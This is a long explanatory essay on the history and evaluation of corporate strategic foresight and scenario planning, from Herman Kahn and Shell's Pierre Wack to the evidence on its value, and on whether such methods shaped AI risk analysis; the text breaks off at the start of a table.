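# How Corporate Strategic Foresight Shaped AI Risk Analysis

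## What is strategic foresight, and how could we tell whether it shaped AI risk analysis?

Strategic foresight is the organised study of possible futures to make better decisions now. Companies, governments and charities practise it, generally looking further ahead than the roughly five years covered by an ordinary strategic plan. The OECD, in *Strategic foresight*, describes it as a structured way of exploring plausible futures and adds that it "is not about predicting a single future". Bereznoy (2017), writing about multinational companies, says corporate foresight has two jobs: to find and analyse changes that could seriously affect a firm in the medium to long term, and to plan a response that its top managers agree on. The second job matters as much as the first, because a study of the future is strategic foresight only if some decision depends on it.

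People who study the dangers of AI also write scenarios, question experts and watch for early warnings. Whether they took these methods from companies is a historical question, separate from the harder question of whether the methods are useful.

### Forecast, scenario and scan

Suppose a woman runs a bakery beside a commuter railway station. Her landlord offers her a ten-year lease and gives her a month to decide.

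She could forecast a 70 per cent chance that more passengers will use the station next year than this year. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that can later be checked against events. Here, the railway will publish a passenger count. One count isn't enough to judge whether 70 per cent was the right probability, but if she makes many such forecasts, she can check whether the things she called 70 per cent likely happened about seven times in ten.

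Or she could write scenarios. In one, office workers come in only three days a week and she loses her Monday and Friday trade. In another, a developer fills the old goods yard with flats, and weekend customers make up the loss. In a third, the railway lets a coffee chain into the ticket hall. Each scenario coherently describes one possible future, and none has a probability attached. She then works out whether she could pay the rent in each, which planners call a stress test. If the lease would ruin her in two of the three, she can ask for the right to leave after five years without deciding which future is coming.

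She could also scan, by reading the council's planning notices every week and asking her regulars about work. If two of them mention that their employer is giving up a floor of its building, that is a weak signal, an early and ambiguous sign of a change that may become important. Companies call this regular search environmental scanning. Governments and scientists call it horizon scanning and use it to look for new risks and opportunities. Scanning gives her a better idea of what her forecasts and scenarios should cover, but it doesn't give her a picture of the future.

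These tools fail in different ways. A forecast can be false, and a scan can miss something. A scenario can hardly be false, since nobody said it would happen, but a set of scenarios can leave out the one development that mattered.

Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation*, a guide for people who assess such work, lists forecasting among the methods of foresight, while the OECD contrasts foresight with prediction. The Russian foresight scholar Leonid Gokhberg, whom Bereznoy quotes, goes further and says that forecasting moves from the present to the future, while foresight moves from the future back to the present. On that view, the baker should start from the shop she wants to own in ten years. Most of the corporate methods do not require working backward, and a foresight exercise can include a forecast.

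### Risk and deep uncertainty

The usual argument for writing scenarios instead of estimating probabilities goes back to the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know, from calculation or past experience, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. An insurer can price the danger of fire in a bakery because it has records from thousands of other shops. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group.

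Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article that followed his famous book, used examples to show what counts as uncertain. Roulette is not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters that are uncertain, such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention.

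The modern term is deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies wherever experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to each other, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. Under this definition, disagreement alone is enough, even if it is only about values. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers, uses a stricter definition, in which even the range of possibilities is unknown. For example, a shopkeeper who listed the threats to her business in early 2019 would probably have left out a pandemic that emptied the offices, so she could not have given it a probability.

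Many analysts reject the distinction, or at least its practical importance. Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty* reports that they think subjective probability (a number for one's own degree of belief) is enough when combined with careful checks on how far the answer depends on the assumptions. A good argument for their view is that anyone who signs a lease is making a bet, whether or not they state the odds. Knight himself conceded that a person facing a single case puts an opinion into the form of a probability and treats it like any other. The reply is that a number can make a guess look more precise than it is, and that carefully weighting the known outcomes does not protect against one that nobody foresaw.

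AI presents both kinds of problem at once. The Government Office for Science maintains that more data cannot resolve uncertainty. That seems too strong, because the Office also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. By METR's measure, the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These measurements support a forecast, though a fallible one, but they help much less in predicting how rival governments will behave once models can complete tasks that take weeks, or what criminals will think of doing.

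### AI risk analysis, and the path that may lead to it

AI risk analysis examines how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, how likely and severe each harm is, and which precautions would reduce it. The companies that build the most capable models do much of this work themselves. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, and independent groups such as METR and Epoch AI measure what models can do and how fast they improve. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 illustrates what the work involves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to that date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the Code must give particular attention to four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear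 weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists risk inventories, scenario analysis and expert consultation among the ways to identify risks, which are then rigorously evaluated. It also mentions forecasting methods.

Much of that vocabulary would be familiar to a corporate planner, and it could plausibly have passed from corporate foresight into AI risk analysis. Bereznoy traces the theory of corporate foresight to the 1950s, to Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military, and separately to Gaston Berger in France. By the 1970s the oil company Shell and the conglomerate General Electric were running long-term scenario planning, though Bereznoy counts them as rare exceptions among big companies. Governments soon followed,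 and the Japan Economic Foundation dates the OECD's use of open-ended futures work to the mid-1970s. National governments also have foresight units, and one of them, the Government Office for Science, produced its 2026 AI scenarios with the AI Security Institute.

### What would count as influence

That sequence of dates is compatible with either inheritance or no inheritance, a problem that has long worried historians of ideas. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of explaining thought by its influences, argued that influence is practically impossible to prove. He is probably right about the claim that Shell's planners changed how AI researchers think. A claim about a method is more modest and can sometimes be checked against papers.

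The best evidence is a documented case of AI risk analysts adopting a foresight method through a citation, a person or an institution. The Government Office for Science names its own Futures Toolkit as a source of the procedure behind its AI scenarios. Authors sometimes cite a method without using it, so it is worth checking that they also followed the steps.

Common ancestry is a weaker relation, in which two groups drew on the same older source and neither took anything from the other. RAND could be such a source here. Kahn worked there in the 1950s, and RAND still publishes methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. An AI analyst could have learned scenario thinking from that tradition without ever encountering corporate foresight.

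Similar methods may also have been invented independently, since people with similar problems often arrive at similar solutions. The EU's Code requires "risk scenarios", which ALLAI describes as a way to anticipate how a risk could show up in the real world. A fire inspector does much the same when she walks through a kitchen. Such a scenario follows one danger to one harm, whereas a corporate planner's scenario describes the whole world in which the firm may have to trade. The shared word is therefore poor evidence that AI risk analysis took the method from corporate foresight. An odd detail that two methods share, such as a peculiar order of steps or an unusual technical term, is better evidence of borrowing than a general likeness.

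Missing documents do not prove that AI risk analysts developed their methods independently. Methods can spread when staff change jobs or consultants run workshops, and little of this is documented. Without records, we can conclude only that the practices are similar and that nobody has shown why.

### What would count as success

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates the quality of a weather forecast, meaning how well it matched what then happened, from its value, meaning how much it benefited the people who used it to make decisions. Foresight needs the same distinction, with a step added between the two. We can ask whether a piece of foresight described the future accurately, whether it changed a decision, and whether the new decision led to a better outcome than the old one would have.

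None of these guarantees the next. The baker may foresee the three-day office week exactly and sign the lease anyway. She may turn it down because of a scenario, then see the flats built and a competitor prosper in her old shop. She may also profit despite being wrong about the future. If she demanded the right to leave after five years because she feared the coffee chain, she can still use it when the office workers stop coming.

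Scenarios are hard to judge by accuracy. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its five scenarios, and BetterEvaluation observes that no future turns out exactly as anyone imagined it. Both points are reasonable, but they make a set of contrasting scenarios almost impossible to contradict, because something in a varied enough set will resemble what happens. A later claim that "one of our scenarios came true" therefore means little unless the planners had said beforehand which one they expected, or somebody had acted on it.

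So the case for scenarios has to rest mainly on their effects on decisions and outcomes, and the evidence for those effects is thin. Fergnani and Woeffray advocate foresight, but they concede in *Why corporate foresight matters according to research* that researchers have done surprisingly little to test its benefits, despite its long history. Some of the studies they summarise compare the same people before and after an exercise. Chermack and Nimon followed nearly 90 managers and executives at an American technology firm and found a shift from a rational towards an intuitive style of decision-making. Phadnis and colleagues found that experts at the US transportation department made more flexible investment choices after working through scenarios. These findings concern how people make decisions and do not show that the resulting roads or products were better.

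Rohrbeck and Kum tracked outcomes at close to 90 multinational European firms over seven years. According to Fergnani and Woeffray's summary, firms whose foresight practices matched the uncertainty of their surroundings had 33 per cent higher profitability than average and 200 per cent higher market capitalisation. These differences are large, but firms were not randomly assigned foresight departments. A company with good managers and money to spare may well have both a foresight team and high profits, even if the team did not produce the profits. The ideal comparison would be with the same company in the same years without foresight, which nobody can observe.

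The comparison becomes even harder with time, because ten or twenty years after an exercise, many other things have also affected the result. BetterEvaluation therefore advises evaluators to ask what foresight contributed rather than whether it was the cause. The field also lacks agreed benchmarks of quality, according to ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand. *Developments and challenges of foresight evaluation* (Ko and Yang, 2024) reviewed 186 papers from thirty years and still called the evaluation of foresight an emerging discipline.

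Much of the available literature was written by practitioners, often long after the event. They know things outsiders do not, but they also know how events turned out, and a planner who remembers the warning that proved right may have forgotten many that did not. Even the literature on evaluation comes partly from inside the profession. *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight* (Gardner, Barela and Bontoux, 2024), a guide written for the Association of Professional Futurists, opens by acknowledging that whether foresight has the desired impact is a "perennial concern" among practitioners. For judging particular cases, documents written before the event are better evidence than later recollections.

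Warnings are hard to score as forecasts, because a warning that people heed can prevent what it describes. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such self-defeating predictions in 1936. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation, which helped bring about the advances in farming that made the famine unlikely. Those forecasts were wrong, but they may have done more good than most accurate ones. Someone whose alarm was simply mistaken can also claim that the warning prevented the harm. To believe that claim, we need some record that people acted because of the warning, and a reason to think their action could have stopped the harm.

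## Where did scenario planning come from, and how does it work?

Scenario planning spread from American nuclear strategy to the oil industry in little more than a decade. Historians can trace most of how this happened because many of the people involved knew each other and wrote about their work.

### Herman Kahn and the Hudson Institute

Herman Kahn joined RAND in 1947 and became an expert in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities by running a process many times with random numbers. He liked to explain it with solitaire. You could find the chance of winning by working through every possible shuffle, which might take longer than a lifetime, or you could estimate it by playing a thousand games and counting the wins. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how Kahn came to distrust such calculations. Analysts often had to simplify a problem so much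 to calculate anything that he thought the answer was less useful than an intuitive judgement about the real problem. In the mid-1950s, he and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished "statistical uncertainty", which mathematics can handle, from "real uncertainty", which arises because people make different assumptions and want different things. Knight had made a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty a generation earlier.

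Kahn used scenarios to think about what he could not calculate. DeWeerd's RAND paper *Political-Military Scenarios* (1967) explains that in American defence planning the word usually meant the political and military events leading up to a crisis. Kahn asked how a war might come about, step by step, and what each government could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or hurry it along. Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009) says he used such stories to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) also covered what would follow an attack. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes scenarios that estimated the number of dead and described how survivors would live and rebuild.

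Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute with two other analysts. From 1964 Hudson sold companies reports and seminars about the future for between $5,000 and $25,000, and IBM and Lockheed were among the first customers. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) explained the institute's method. They began with very long-term trends, such as urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, which they expected to last at least another thirty-three years. They then projected population, economic output and similar quantities forward. This gave them a "surprise-free" projection, the one that would surprise them less than any other specific future. From it they developed a "standard world" and several "canonical variations".

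That is closer to forecasting than Kahn's stories about war were. The two men also listed a hundred fields in which they thought innovation was almost certain by the end of the century, including human hibernation for hours or days at a time. Kahn's shift towards forecasting may explain why accounts of him disagree. Millett says he saw no value in using probabilities in scenarios, while Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, say that the American approach came to emphasise them.

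### The Californian and French schools

According to Millett, the corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell approached Kahn in the 1960s. Wilson's team finished its scenarios first. It described four futures for the American consumer market by 1980 and gave each a rough probability. Wilson and Wack both used "scenario" to mean the state of the world at the end, however it had come about, rather than a chain of events starting from the present, as Kahn had.

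Wilson later moved to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, and gave up probabilities under Wack's influence. The SRI and Shell planners worked so closely that years later they argued over who had invented the method. SRI also had its own tradition of studying alternative futures, which the engineer Willis Harman and his associates had pursued there since 1967. Fosbrook traces their ideas partly to LSD experiments, parapsychology and Eastern philosophy. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, describe the group's technique as a table with a column for each scenario, such as the expected future, the best case, the worst case and something very different. The rows cover subjects such as population and technology. Participants fill in the cells, then read down a column to see one whole future or along a row to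 compare one subject across all the scenarios.

In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger and the political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a form of scenario planning at about the same time as Kahn. Wilkinson and Kupers say the French focused on what should happen. Michel Godet later developed computer programs for this school to build and rank scenarios. By 2005 there were so many versions of scenario planning that Bradfield, Wright and colleagues repeated another writer's complaint of "methodological chaos" in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (2005). They sorted the versions into three schools: the French school, the intuitive storytelling of Shell, and a quantitative school founded by two of Kahn's former RAND colleagues.

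Wack and Ted Newland, who led the work at Shell, knew both the American and French traditions. They asked only that a scenario be plausible. They rejected probabilities and declined to say what ought to happen.

Shell's scenario planning certainly drew on Kahn's work. In *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Wack (1985) wrote that his colleagues at Shell's French company knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archive, places Wack and Newland at a 1967 Hudson exercise that produced a harmonious "standard world" and a troubled "world of internal contradictions". Shell used both in its own first exercise, renaming the standard world the "Belle Epoque". Its planners also adopted Kahn's phrase "surprise-free".

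### What Shell was replacing

In 1965 Shell introduced a computer system called Unified Planning Machinery. It covered the whole business, from oil well to filling station, and planned six years ahead, the first year in detail and the other five in outline. Wack thought managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same".

If a company's sales have grown by 7 per cent a year and its planners assume they will continue to do so, its plan will call for about 50 per cent more capacity by the sixth year. If growth stops after the third year, the company will end up with about 22 per cent more capacity than it needs. Oil companies could not easily correct such a mistake. By Wack's figures, a new facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so a six-year plan covered at most about the first year of its operation. Wack thought forecasts were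 dangerous because they were often right, so managers still trusted them when conditions changed.

Also in 1965, Shell gave Newland a cubicle on the eighteenth floor of its London headquarters and told him to think about the future. Studies of the year 2000 followed, and Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. They concluded that the oil market, which had long favoured buyers, would come to favour sellers. Spare production capacity would almost vanish, and the Gulf states would limit their output. Since the computer system relied on forecasts that now looked doubtful, Shell began experimenting with scenarios in 1971. It recommended scenarios to the whole group in 1973 and then phased out the computer system.

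### Wack's method

Wack began with a grid. Around 1970 Shell's French company faced two large uncertainties. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, might prove plentiful or scarce. The French state, which favoured national oil companies and severely limited Shell's market share, might keep its rules or loosen them to comply with European policy. Two possibilities for gas and two for the rules gave four scenarios. Wack named only the combinations, but their consequences for Shell are easy to work out:

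| | Oil rules stay the same | Oil rules loosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Gas is plentiful** | Gas takes customers from oil, and Shell's share stays limited | Shell can compete freely, but gas takes customers from oil |
| **Gas is scarce** | Demand for oil is strong, but Shell's share stays limited | Demand for oil is strong, and Shell can compete freely for it |

The grid was little use to a manager deciding whether to build a refinery in France. The scenario in the bottom right-hand box was a reason to build, but the one in the top left-hand box was a reason not to. The manager already knew that gas might be scarce and that the government might change its rules, and the grid didn't help in judging which scenario was more likely or what would lead the government to change them. Wack wrote that the exercise produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions", and he called such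 scenarios "first-generation".

Shell's planners made the same mistake on a larger scale with four world scenarios. In one, existing trends continued without surprises. In another, oil-producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel. In a third, the economy grew at half the expected rate, and in a fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Each scenario was internally consistent, but top management could do nothing with them. These managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling, but they had geological theory and comparable sites to guide those decisions, whereas the scenarios gave them nothing similar.

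The first-generation scenarios were still useful to the planners. By studying how the uncertainties affected each other, they found that some things that looked uncertain were already settled. Wack called these predetermined elements and illustrated them with the Ganges. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, a flood will reach Rishikesh, in the Himalayan foothills, within two days, then Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that.

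Shell's planners looked for the equivalent in oil. In the United States, oil production had peaked, natural gas production levelled off in 1972, and too few nuclear plants were working. Demand for energy was still rising, so imported oil would have to supply most of the increase. Japan's industrial output had grown from 40 per cent of Britain's in 1953 to more than double by 1970, and its demand for oil was growing by about a fifth every year.

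The planners then asked what each main actor would want to do. In every scenario, Iran's reserves would start to shrink relative to its production after about five years, so its government would gain more by raising the price than by producing more. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but in most scenarios that would earn the country more than it could usefully spend. The Saudi oil minister said in 1972 that oil left in the ground would be more profitable than money in the bank. Wack sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and ability to spend the revenue, and concluded that no country had plenty of both. The producers with the most oil therefore had little reason to sell it as fast as the West wanted. This sorting also used two axes, but it organised facts about countries instead of guesses about the future.

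In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. In the A family, oil supplies fell short around 1975, and the scenarios differed in how governments and markets responded. In the B family there was enough oil, and the planners wrote it mainly to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One B scenario assumed ten years of low growth. Another, called "three miracles", assumed huge discoveries everywhere at once, producers willing to drain their only asset, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent in each oil province. If the finds were independent, the chance of success in just three provinces would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 per cent.

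Managers liked the presentation, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on it. He concluded that scenarios had to change managers' picture of the world, because that picture limited the options they considered. He called scenarios that did so "decision scenarios". For the 1973 set, his team treated the oil shortage as certain but left open its date, the size of the price rise and the reactions of governments. The team told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining managers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shortage came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

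Wack published this account twelve years later and had a reputation to protect, so it may make the process look tidier than it was. *Ghost in a Shell* argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence how governments and the public saw the future of oil. Wack's article partly supports this, since he says the managers who saw the 1972 scenarios decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Such influence would not show that the scenarios improved Shell's own decisions.

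### The two-axis grid

Peter Schwartz learned scenario planning at SRI, ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and in 1988 helped found Global Business Network, a consultancy in California. His book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) made a two-axis grid the usual way to build scenarios. To use it, a group starts with a decision and lists the forces that could affect it. The group picks the two forces that are most important and most uncertain, and turns each into an axis with opposite outcomes at its ends. The axes cross to make four boxes. The group names each box, writes a story for it and asks what that future would mean for the decision.

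Bishop and colleagues credit Wack with creating this grid. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both worked at Shell and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of its scenario work, say that such grids were never central there, and that people associate them with Shell because Schwartz promoted them afterwards. Wack's article supports their account, because it presents the grid as a first attempt that did not help anyone decide. A careful user of Schwartz's version goes further than Wack's French team did, by writing the stories and working out what they imply. But a workshop can easily leave out the search for predetermined elements and the study of what each actor wants, which made Wack's later scenarios more than a grid.

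### Delphi and morphological analysis

Planners can use the Delphi method to gather expert opinion for a scenario or forecast. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it at RAND starting in the 1950s. The experts answer separately and anonymously, so that nobody feels pressure to agree with the most senior person. They then see a summary of the group's answers and answer again.

Suppose that in 1970 a planner asks five experts what share of French energy will come from natural gas in 1985. They reply 5, 8, 10, 12 and 30 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 10. The planner sends everyone the five figures without names and asks the experts who gave the highest and lowest to explain their answers. The high expert writes that the Dutch gas fields are larger than most people realise, and the low expert writes that pipelines take years to build. In the second round the experts answer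 8, 10, 12, 14 and 20. The median has risen to 12, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 12.

The planner cannot tell from these numbers why the experts changed their answers. They may have learned something from the reasons, or they may have disliked disagreeing with the group. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since all five could have overlooked the same thing.

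Morphological analysis can handle more than the grid's two factors. The planner lists the factors that seem to matter and several possible values for each, then builds a scenario by choosing one value for every factor. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five factors with three values each, which makes 243 (3⁵) combinations.

243 scenarios are too many to read, so the planner removes those that contradict themselves. The planner only needs to compare the values two at a time, which takes 90 comparisons. If plentiful gas cannot coexist with rapid growth in coal, for instance, that one judgement eliminates 27 combinations, because the other three factors could each take any of three values. The planner then chooses a few contrasting scenarios from those that remain. Godet's program MORPHOL does this, and can also favour combinations that the user thinks more likely. Bishop and colleagues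 doubt that anyone can judge so many pairs reliably. Unlike a workshop grid, though, the analysis records every combination that someone ruled out and why.

### Arbitrary axes

The choice of axes largely determines what a grid can reveal. A group with ten candidate forces could draw 45 grids but usually draws only one. If the baker had chosen office attendance and new flats as her axes, all four of her scenarios could have left out the coffee chain in the ticket hall. Bishop and colleagues, who otherwise praise the technique, think it almost impossible to capture the future's uncertainties in two dimensions.

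Practitioners reply that people have to remember and use the results. Shell began with sets of six or seven scenarios, which Wack later thought far too many. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to treat the middle one as the forecast, and in 1989 Shell settled on two. A manager can keep two or four stories in mind during a meeting, but not a table of 243 combinations. This is a good reason to present few scenarios, but a group can still consider many factors. It could carry out a morphological analysis first and then present four of the results, or draw a second grid with different axes to see what the first had missed.

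### Scenarios without probabilities

Planners have argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios since Wack and Wilson took opposite sides. Millett sets out both cases. Opponents say that a probability makes a scenario look like a prediction, and that managers will then plan only for the most likely future, although an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. They also find that teams can agree on whether a scenario is plausible but seldom on how probable it is.

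Millett, by contrast, sees a case for assigning probabilities, because managers do not treat scenarios equally anyway. They favour the ones they find interesting, which are often the ones they would like to happen. A person who has to name a probability must also explain it, and colleagues can then challenge the explanation. Millett spent much of his career at Battelle, a research institute whose scenario software used up to 24 factors. Experts gave each possible value of a factor a starting probability and estimated how it would affect the others. For example, plentiful gas would make high demand for oil less likely. The program then adjusted the probabilities and showed which combinations came up most often. Millett had run at least a hundred such projects and sold this kind of work, so he had a commercial interest in it. Even so, he recommended probabilities only for organisations with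 the time and inclination to use them.

Some opponents of probabilities ask managers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely, but with four scenarios that amounts to giving each a probability of 25 per cent and leaving none for the futures that nobody wrote down. Wack's team also relied on a probability when it suited them, since the exploration staff's 30 per cent estimate made the "three miracles" unbelievable.

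A decision often requires a rough idea of likelihood. Suppose the baker's landlord wants £5,000 for the right to leave after five years, and that leaving would save her £40,000 if her trade collapsed. A stress test can show her that the right would help in a collapse, but to decide whether to buy it, she has to judge whether the chance of a collapse is above one in eight, since £5,000 is an eighth of £40,000. If she thinks the chance is between a quarter and a half, she can buy without settling on a figure. Some practitioners now combine scenarios with calculations like this. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Smit and Moraitis that adds financial models to scenarios, because stories alone lack the numbers a company needs to time an investment or price a bid.

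### Vivid stories

Adding detail to a story often makes it feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 33 per cent. When people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its own parts, psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Scenario writers are especially prone to it because they add detail on purpose.

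Kahn argued that detail forces analysts to face practical difficulties they could avoid in a general discussion. Wack's experience in 1972 also supports the use of detail, because most of Shell's decision centres had heard the planners' reasoning and carried on as before. Newland described the work as trying to "manipulate people into being open-minded". As safeguards, Shell wrote more than one story and replaced the stories before managers grew attached to them.

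Vivid scenarios don't always persuade people, either. In 2005 the head of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team wrote three scenarios that took account of private companies' growing abilities in space. According to a study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, many of the centre's leaders thought private human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote others closer to what they already believed. Private human spaceflight did arrive within the strategy's twenty years, and SpaceX has been carrying NASA's astronauts into orbit since 2020.

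## Did scenario planning work for Shell and other companies?

Shell's planners warned of an oil crisis more than a year before it came, and some of the company's managers prepared for it. It is much less certain that Shell made more money as a result, and researchers who have studied other companies have not shown that foresight increases profits.

### What Shell's planners expected

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, quotes many of the company's internal scenario reports in his memoir, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). According to Jefferson, Shell's forecasters apparently could not imagine in January 1971 that oil would cost more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985. Later that year, the planners wrote four bolder scenarios, in all of which the oil-producing countries took more tax from 1975, when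 they were due to renegotiate their Teheran price agreement with the oil companies. In September 1972 Wack and his team went further and predicted a disruption of supply in 1975. In their January 1973 report they were less exact about the date, and expected sudden changes in price and supply sometime before 1980.

War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in October 1973. Arab producers stopped selling oil to countries that supported Israel, and by Shell's figures the price of crude rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. The crisis came roughly two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had suggested. It was also more severe than the planners had allowed for, since the highest price in their January 1973 report was $6.15.

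Shell's planners understood why oil producers would soon be able to force up the price, but they predicted neither the month nor the cause of the 1973 oil shock. They expected producers to hold back oil because it would be worth more later, whereas producers imposed the embargo as a weapon in a war. For a company deciding how many refineries to build, understanding why producers could raise the price was probably more useful than knowing the month.

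Later accounts can make Shell's warning look sharper than it was. Wack presents "the rapids", an image of a river carrying the company into turbulent water, as part of the 1973 scenarios. Jefferson says the planners introduced it in a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Wack may have used the image earlier in his talks, but the reports Shell issued before October 1973 are more reliable evidence of what the planners knew. One of these, from May 1973, set out a single scenario in which the oil market threatened the prosperity of the industrial world. The planners conceded in it that they were making "an extreme assumption".

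Other oil companies also warned governments of imminent shortages, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history that draws on Wack's papers and British government archives. Turnbull calls this a logical fear, given the growing strength of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. President Nixon publicly faced the prospect of a fuel shortage in 1972, according to *Ghost in a Shell*. Jefferson recalled half a century later that, before joining Shell, he told its chairman, Sir David Barran, to expect an oil price of $10 to $12 once the Teheran agreement expired. A recollection that late deserves some caution. People could evidently foresee the crisis without scenarios, so if scenarios gave Shell an advantage over its competitors, it must have come from how the company used the warning.

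### What Shell did with the warning

Wack admitted that most of Shell's important decision centres did not act on the 1972 scenarios. He thought the 1973 set did better, but wrote that the events of that October, including the oil embargo, converted any managers who still had doubts. The scenarios may still have helped those managers make sense of the embargo. According to Wack, Shell's companies from Finland to New Zealand shared an understanding of what was happening, and Shell gave them more freedom to respond in their own way, which let them adjust faster. This is plausible, though Wack did not compare their speed with that of Shell's competitors.

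In a book celebrating forty years of its scenarios, Shell credits them with gains "running into the billions of dollars" in the 1970s, from refineries and other installations that it sold or decided not to replace. A company that expects demand to grow slowly can save a great deal by not building refineries, but to check the figure we would need to know what Shell would have built or kept without the scenarios. After October 1973, every oil company could see that expensive oil would hold back demand. We can therefore give the scenarios full credit only for decisions that Shell made in the thirteen months between Wack's presentation and the embargo. After that, we can credit them only with whatever Shell did sooner or better than it would have done anyway.

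Another well-known success dates from 1981, when Shell sold its surplus oil before a glut developed and prices collapsed. Other oil companies had built up their stocks after war broke out between Iran and Iraq. This account comes from the *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article, though people often attribute it to Wack himself. The magazine did not explain how a scenario had led to the sale or how much Shell gained from it.

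Jefferson's memoir partly supports the story. In November 1979 Shell's European planners, including Jefferson, issued a scenario called "Hard Times", in which the oil price rose sharply and then fell. Jefferson says he used it in 1981 to talk Shell's refining planners out of an expansion that their senior managers wanted. But he also says Wack and Newland did not prepare soon enough for the fall in prices. If he is right, some of the credit for Shell's caution belongs to planners outside Wack's famous central team.

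### The historians' dispute

Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios improved Shell's strategy or profits, and attributes much of their reputation to articles and books about them. Napier Collyns, a member of Wack's team who later worked on Shell's public relations in New York, arranged for the *Harvard Business Review* to publish Wack's articles. He also recommended Wack as a subject to Harriet Rubin, an editor who was starting a line of business books about unconventional thinkers. Rubin commissioned the journalist Art Kleiner, who portrayed Wack as a corporate heretic with mystical training. Kleiner then ghostwrote *The Art of the Long View*, the book in which Peter Schwartz popularised the two-axis grid.

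Earlier accounts from inside Shell were much more ordinary. Two of its energy economists wrote about the scenarios in 1979, and André Bénard, one of its managing directors, did so in 1980. All three described a practical way to think about oil supply and demand, and none mentioned Wack. Fosbrook's evidence about how the legend grew is persuasive, but it cannot show that the scenarios had no effect, because a useful method can also attract good publicity.

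Turnbull welcomes Fosbrook's scepticism but replies that Wack's papers show his forecasts did influence Shell. However, Turnbull mainly studies how the scenarios reached the British government, and we can't infer from their influence on ministers which of Shell's investments changed.

In 1971 Shell's planners thought that higher oil prices would encourage the use of coal and nuclear power. Jefferson says this led Shell in 1973 to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Jimmy Davidson, head of planning at the time, also recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and it sold its share back to Gulf.

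This supports Turnbull's view that the scenarios had influence, but the investment was an expensive failure. It may still have been a sensible bet, since the price of oil did rise much as the planners had imagined. However, Jefferson says that some people could already see in 1971 that nuclear plants would take a long time to build, a problem Shell's planners accepted only in 1978.

### Hits and misses after 1973

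Jefferson's memoir allows a rough comparison between what Shell's planners wrote and what happened:

| Date of report | What the planners wrote | What happened |
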